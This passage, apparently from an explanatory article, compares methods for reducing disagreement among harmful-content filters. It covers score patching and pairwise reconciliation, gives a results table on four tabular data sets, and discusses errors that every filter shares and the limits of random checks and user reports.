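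Four harmful neighbours out of five hardly justify the score of 1 in this example. The method ignores the harmless neighbour when it calculates the size of the correction. It can also push scores too low, because it moves them towards zero when all five neighbours are harmless, which will often happen when harm is rare. Filters may then agree because they have stopped flagging unusual messages.

**Pairwise reconciliation** starts with the two models that disagree most and proceeds as follows:

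1. Find the validation examples on which one model scores clearly higher than the other.
2. Identify which of the two has the larger squared error on those examples.
3. Shift that model's scores towards the true labels and the average of all the models.
4. Keep the change if it reduces the error by a set amount, and apply the same shift to new inputs on which the two models disagree in the same direction.
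5. Repeat with the pairs that now disagree most.

For example, suppose a filter's average score on such a group is 0.70, 30% of the group's examples are harmful, and the average score across all the filters is 0.40. Matching the labels would take a shift of −0.40, and matching the average of the filters would take a shift of −0.30. If the two count equally, the shift is −0.35, which lowers the filter's average score to 0.35.

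The researchers tested the methods on 25 models for each of four tabular data sets. They counted two models as disagreeing when their scores differed by more than 0.05, even if the labels were the same. The table shows percentage changes compared with averaging the models' scores.

| Data set | Patching: disagreement | Patching: accuracy | Reconciliation: disagreement | Reconciliation: accuracy | All three: disagreement | All three: accuracy |
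|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income | −40.0% | −0.5% | −99.7% | +0.3% | −98.8% | +0.3% |
| COMPAS | −18.9% | −1.8% | −99.8% | −0.7% | −99.0% | −0.7% |
| Moving home | −20.8% | −0.8% | −90.5% | +1.0% | −87.7% | +0.9% |
| Travel time | −21.9% | −4.2% | −96.1% | +2.6% | −95.6% | +2.4% |

Reconciliation removed almost all the disagreement, with little effect on accuracy in most cases. Patching removed much less and lowered accuracy on every data set. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that five neighbours were too few. With outlier correction but no patching, reconciliation reduced disagreement by only 57% to 67%.

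Majority voting doesn't reduce disagreement by their measures, because it leaves the 25 models unchanged. This is consistent with the benefit calculated earlier, which concerns whether two separately built votes agree.

Reconciliation has not passed that second kind of test. The 25 reconciled models agree because the method adjusted them to one another using the same validation data. Another team that started with different models and validation data could reach a different consensus. A fair test would repeat the whole process several times and count how often the final labels differ.

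The method also needs enough labelled examples in each region of disagreement. If two filters differ on 200 validation messages and only three are harmful, a single labelling error could change which filter the method corrects. The method does not address errors that the models share. Reconciliation alone reduced a measure of local error by only 1% to 5%.

### Errors that every filter shares

A company could eliminate disagreement by never replacing its filter, but that filter could still be consistently wrong. Methods based on conflicts between filters cannot find a harmful message that every filter confidently passes.

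Random checks can find such messages, but slowly. If every filter passes the same 99,000 messages and 80 of them are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one harmful message on average. User reports and appeals are more efficient because they direct reviewers to likely mistakes, but they miss harm that nobody reports, including most harm in private conversations with chatbots.

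A team can also compare its filter with one trained on different data, such as another company's. The other filter is less likely to share the same accidental rules, but it may define harm differently. Reviewers therefore need to judge the messages the filters disagree on against their own company's policy, without seeing which filter flagged them.
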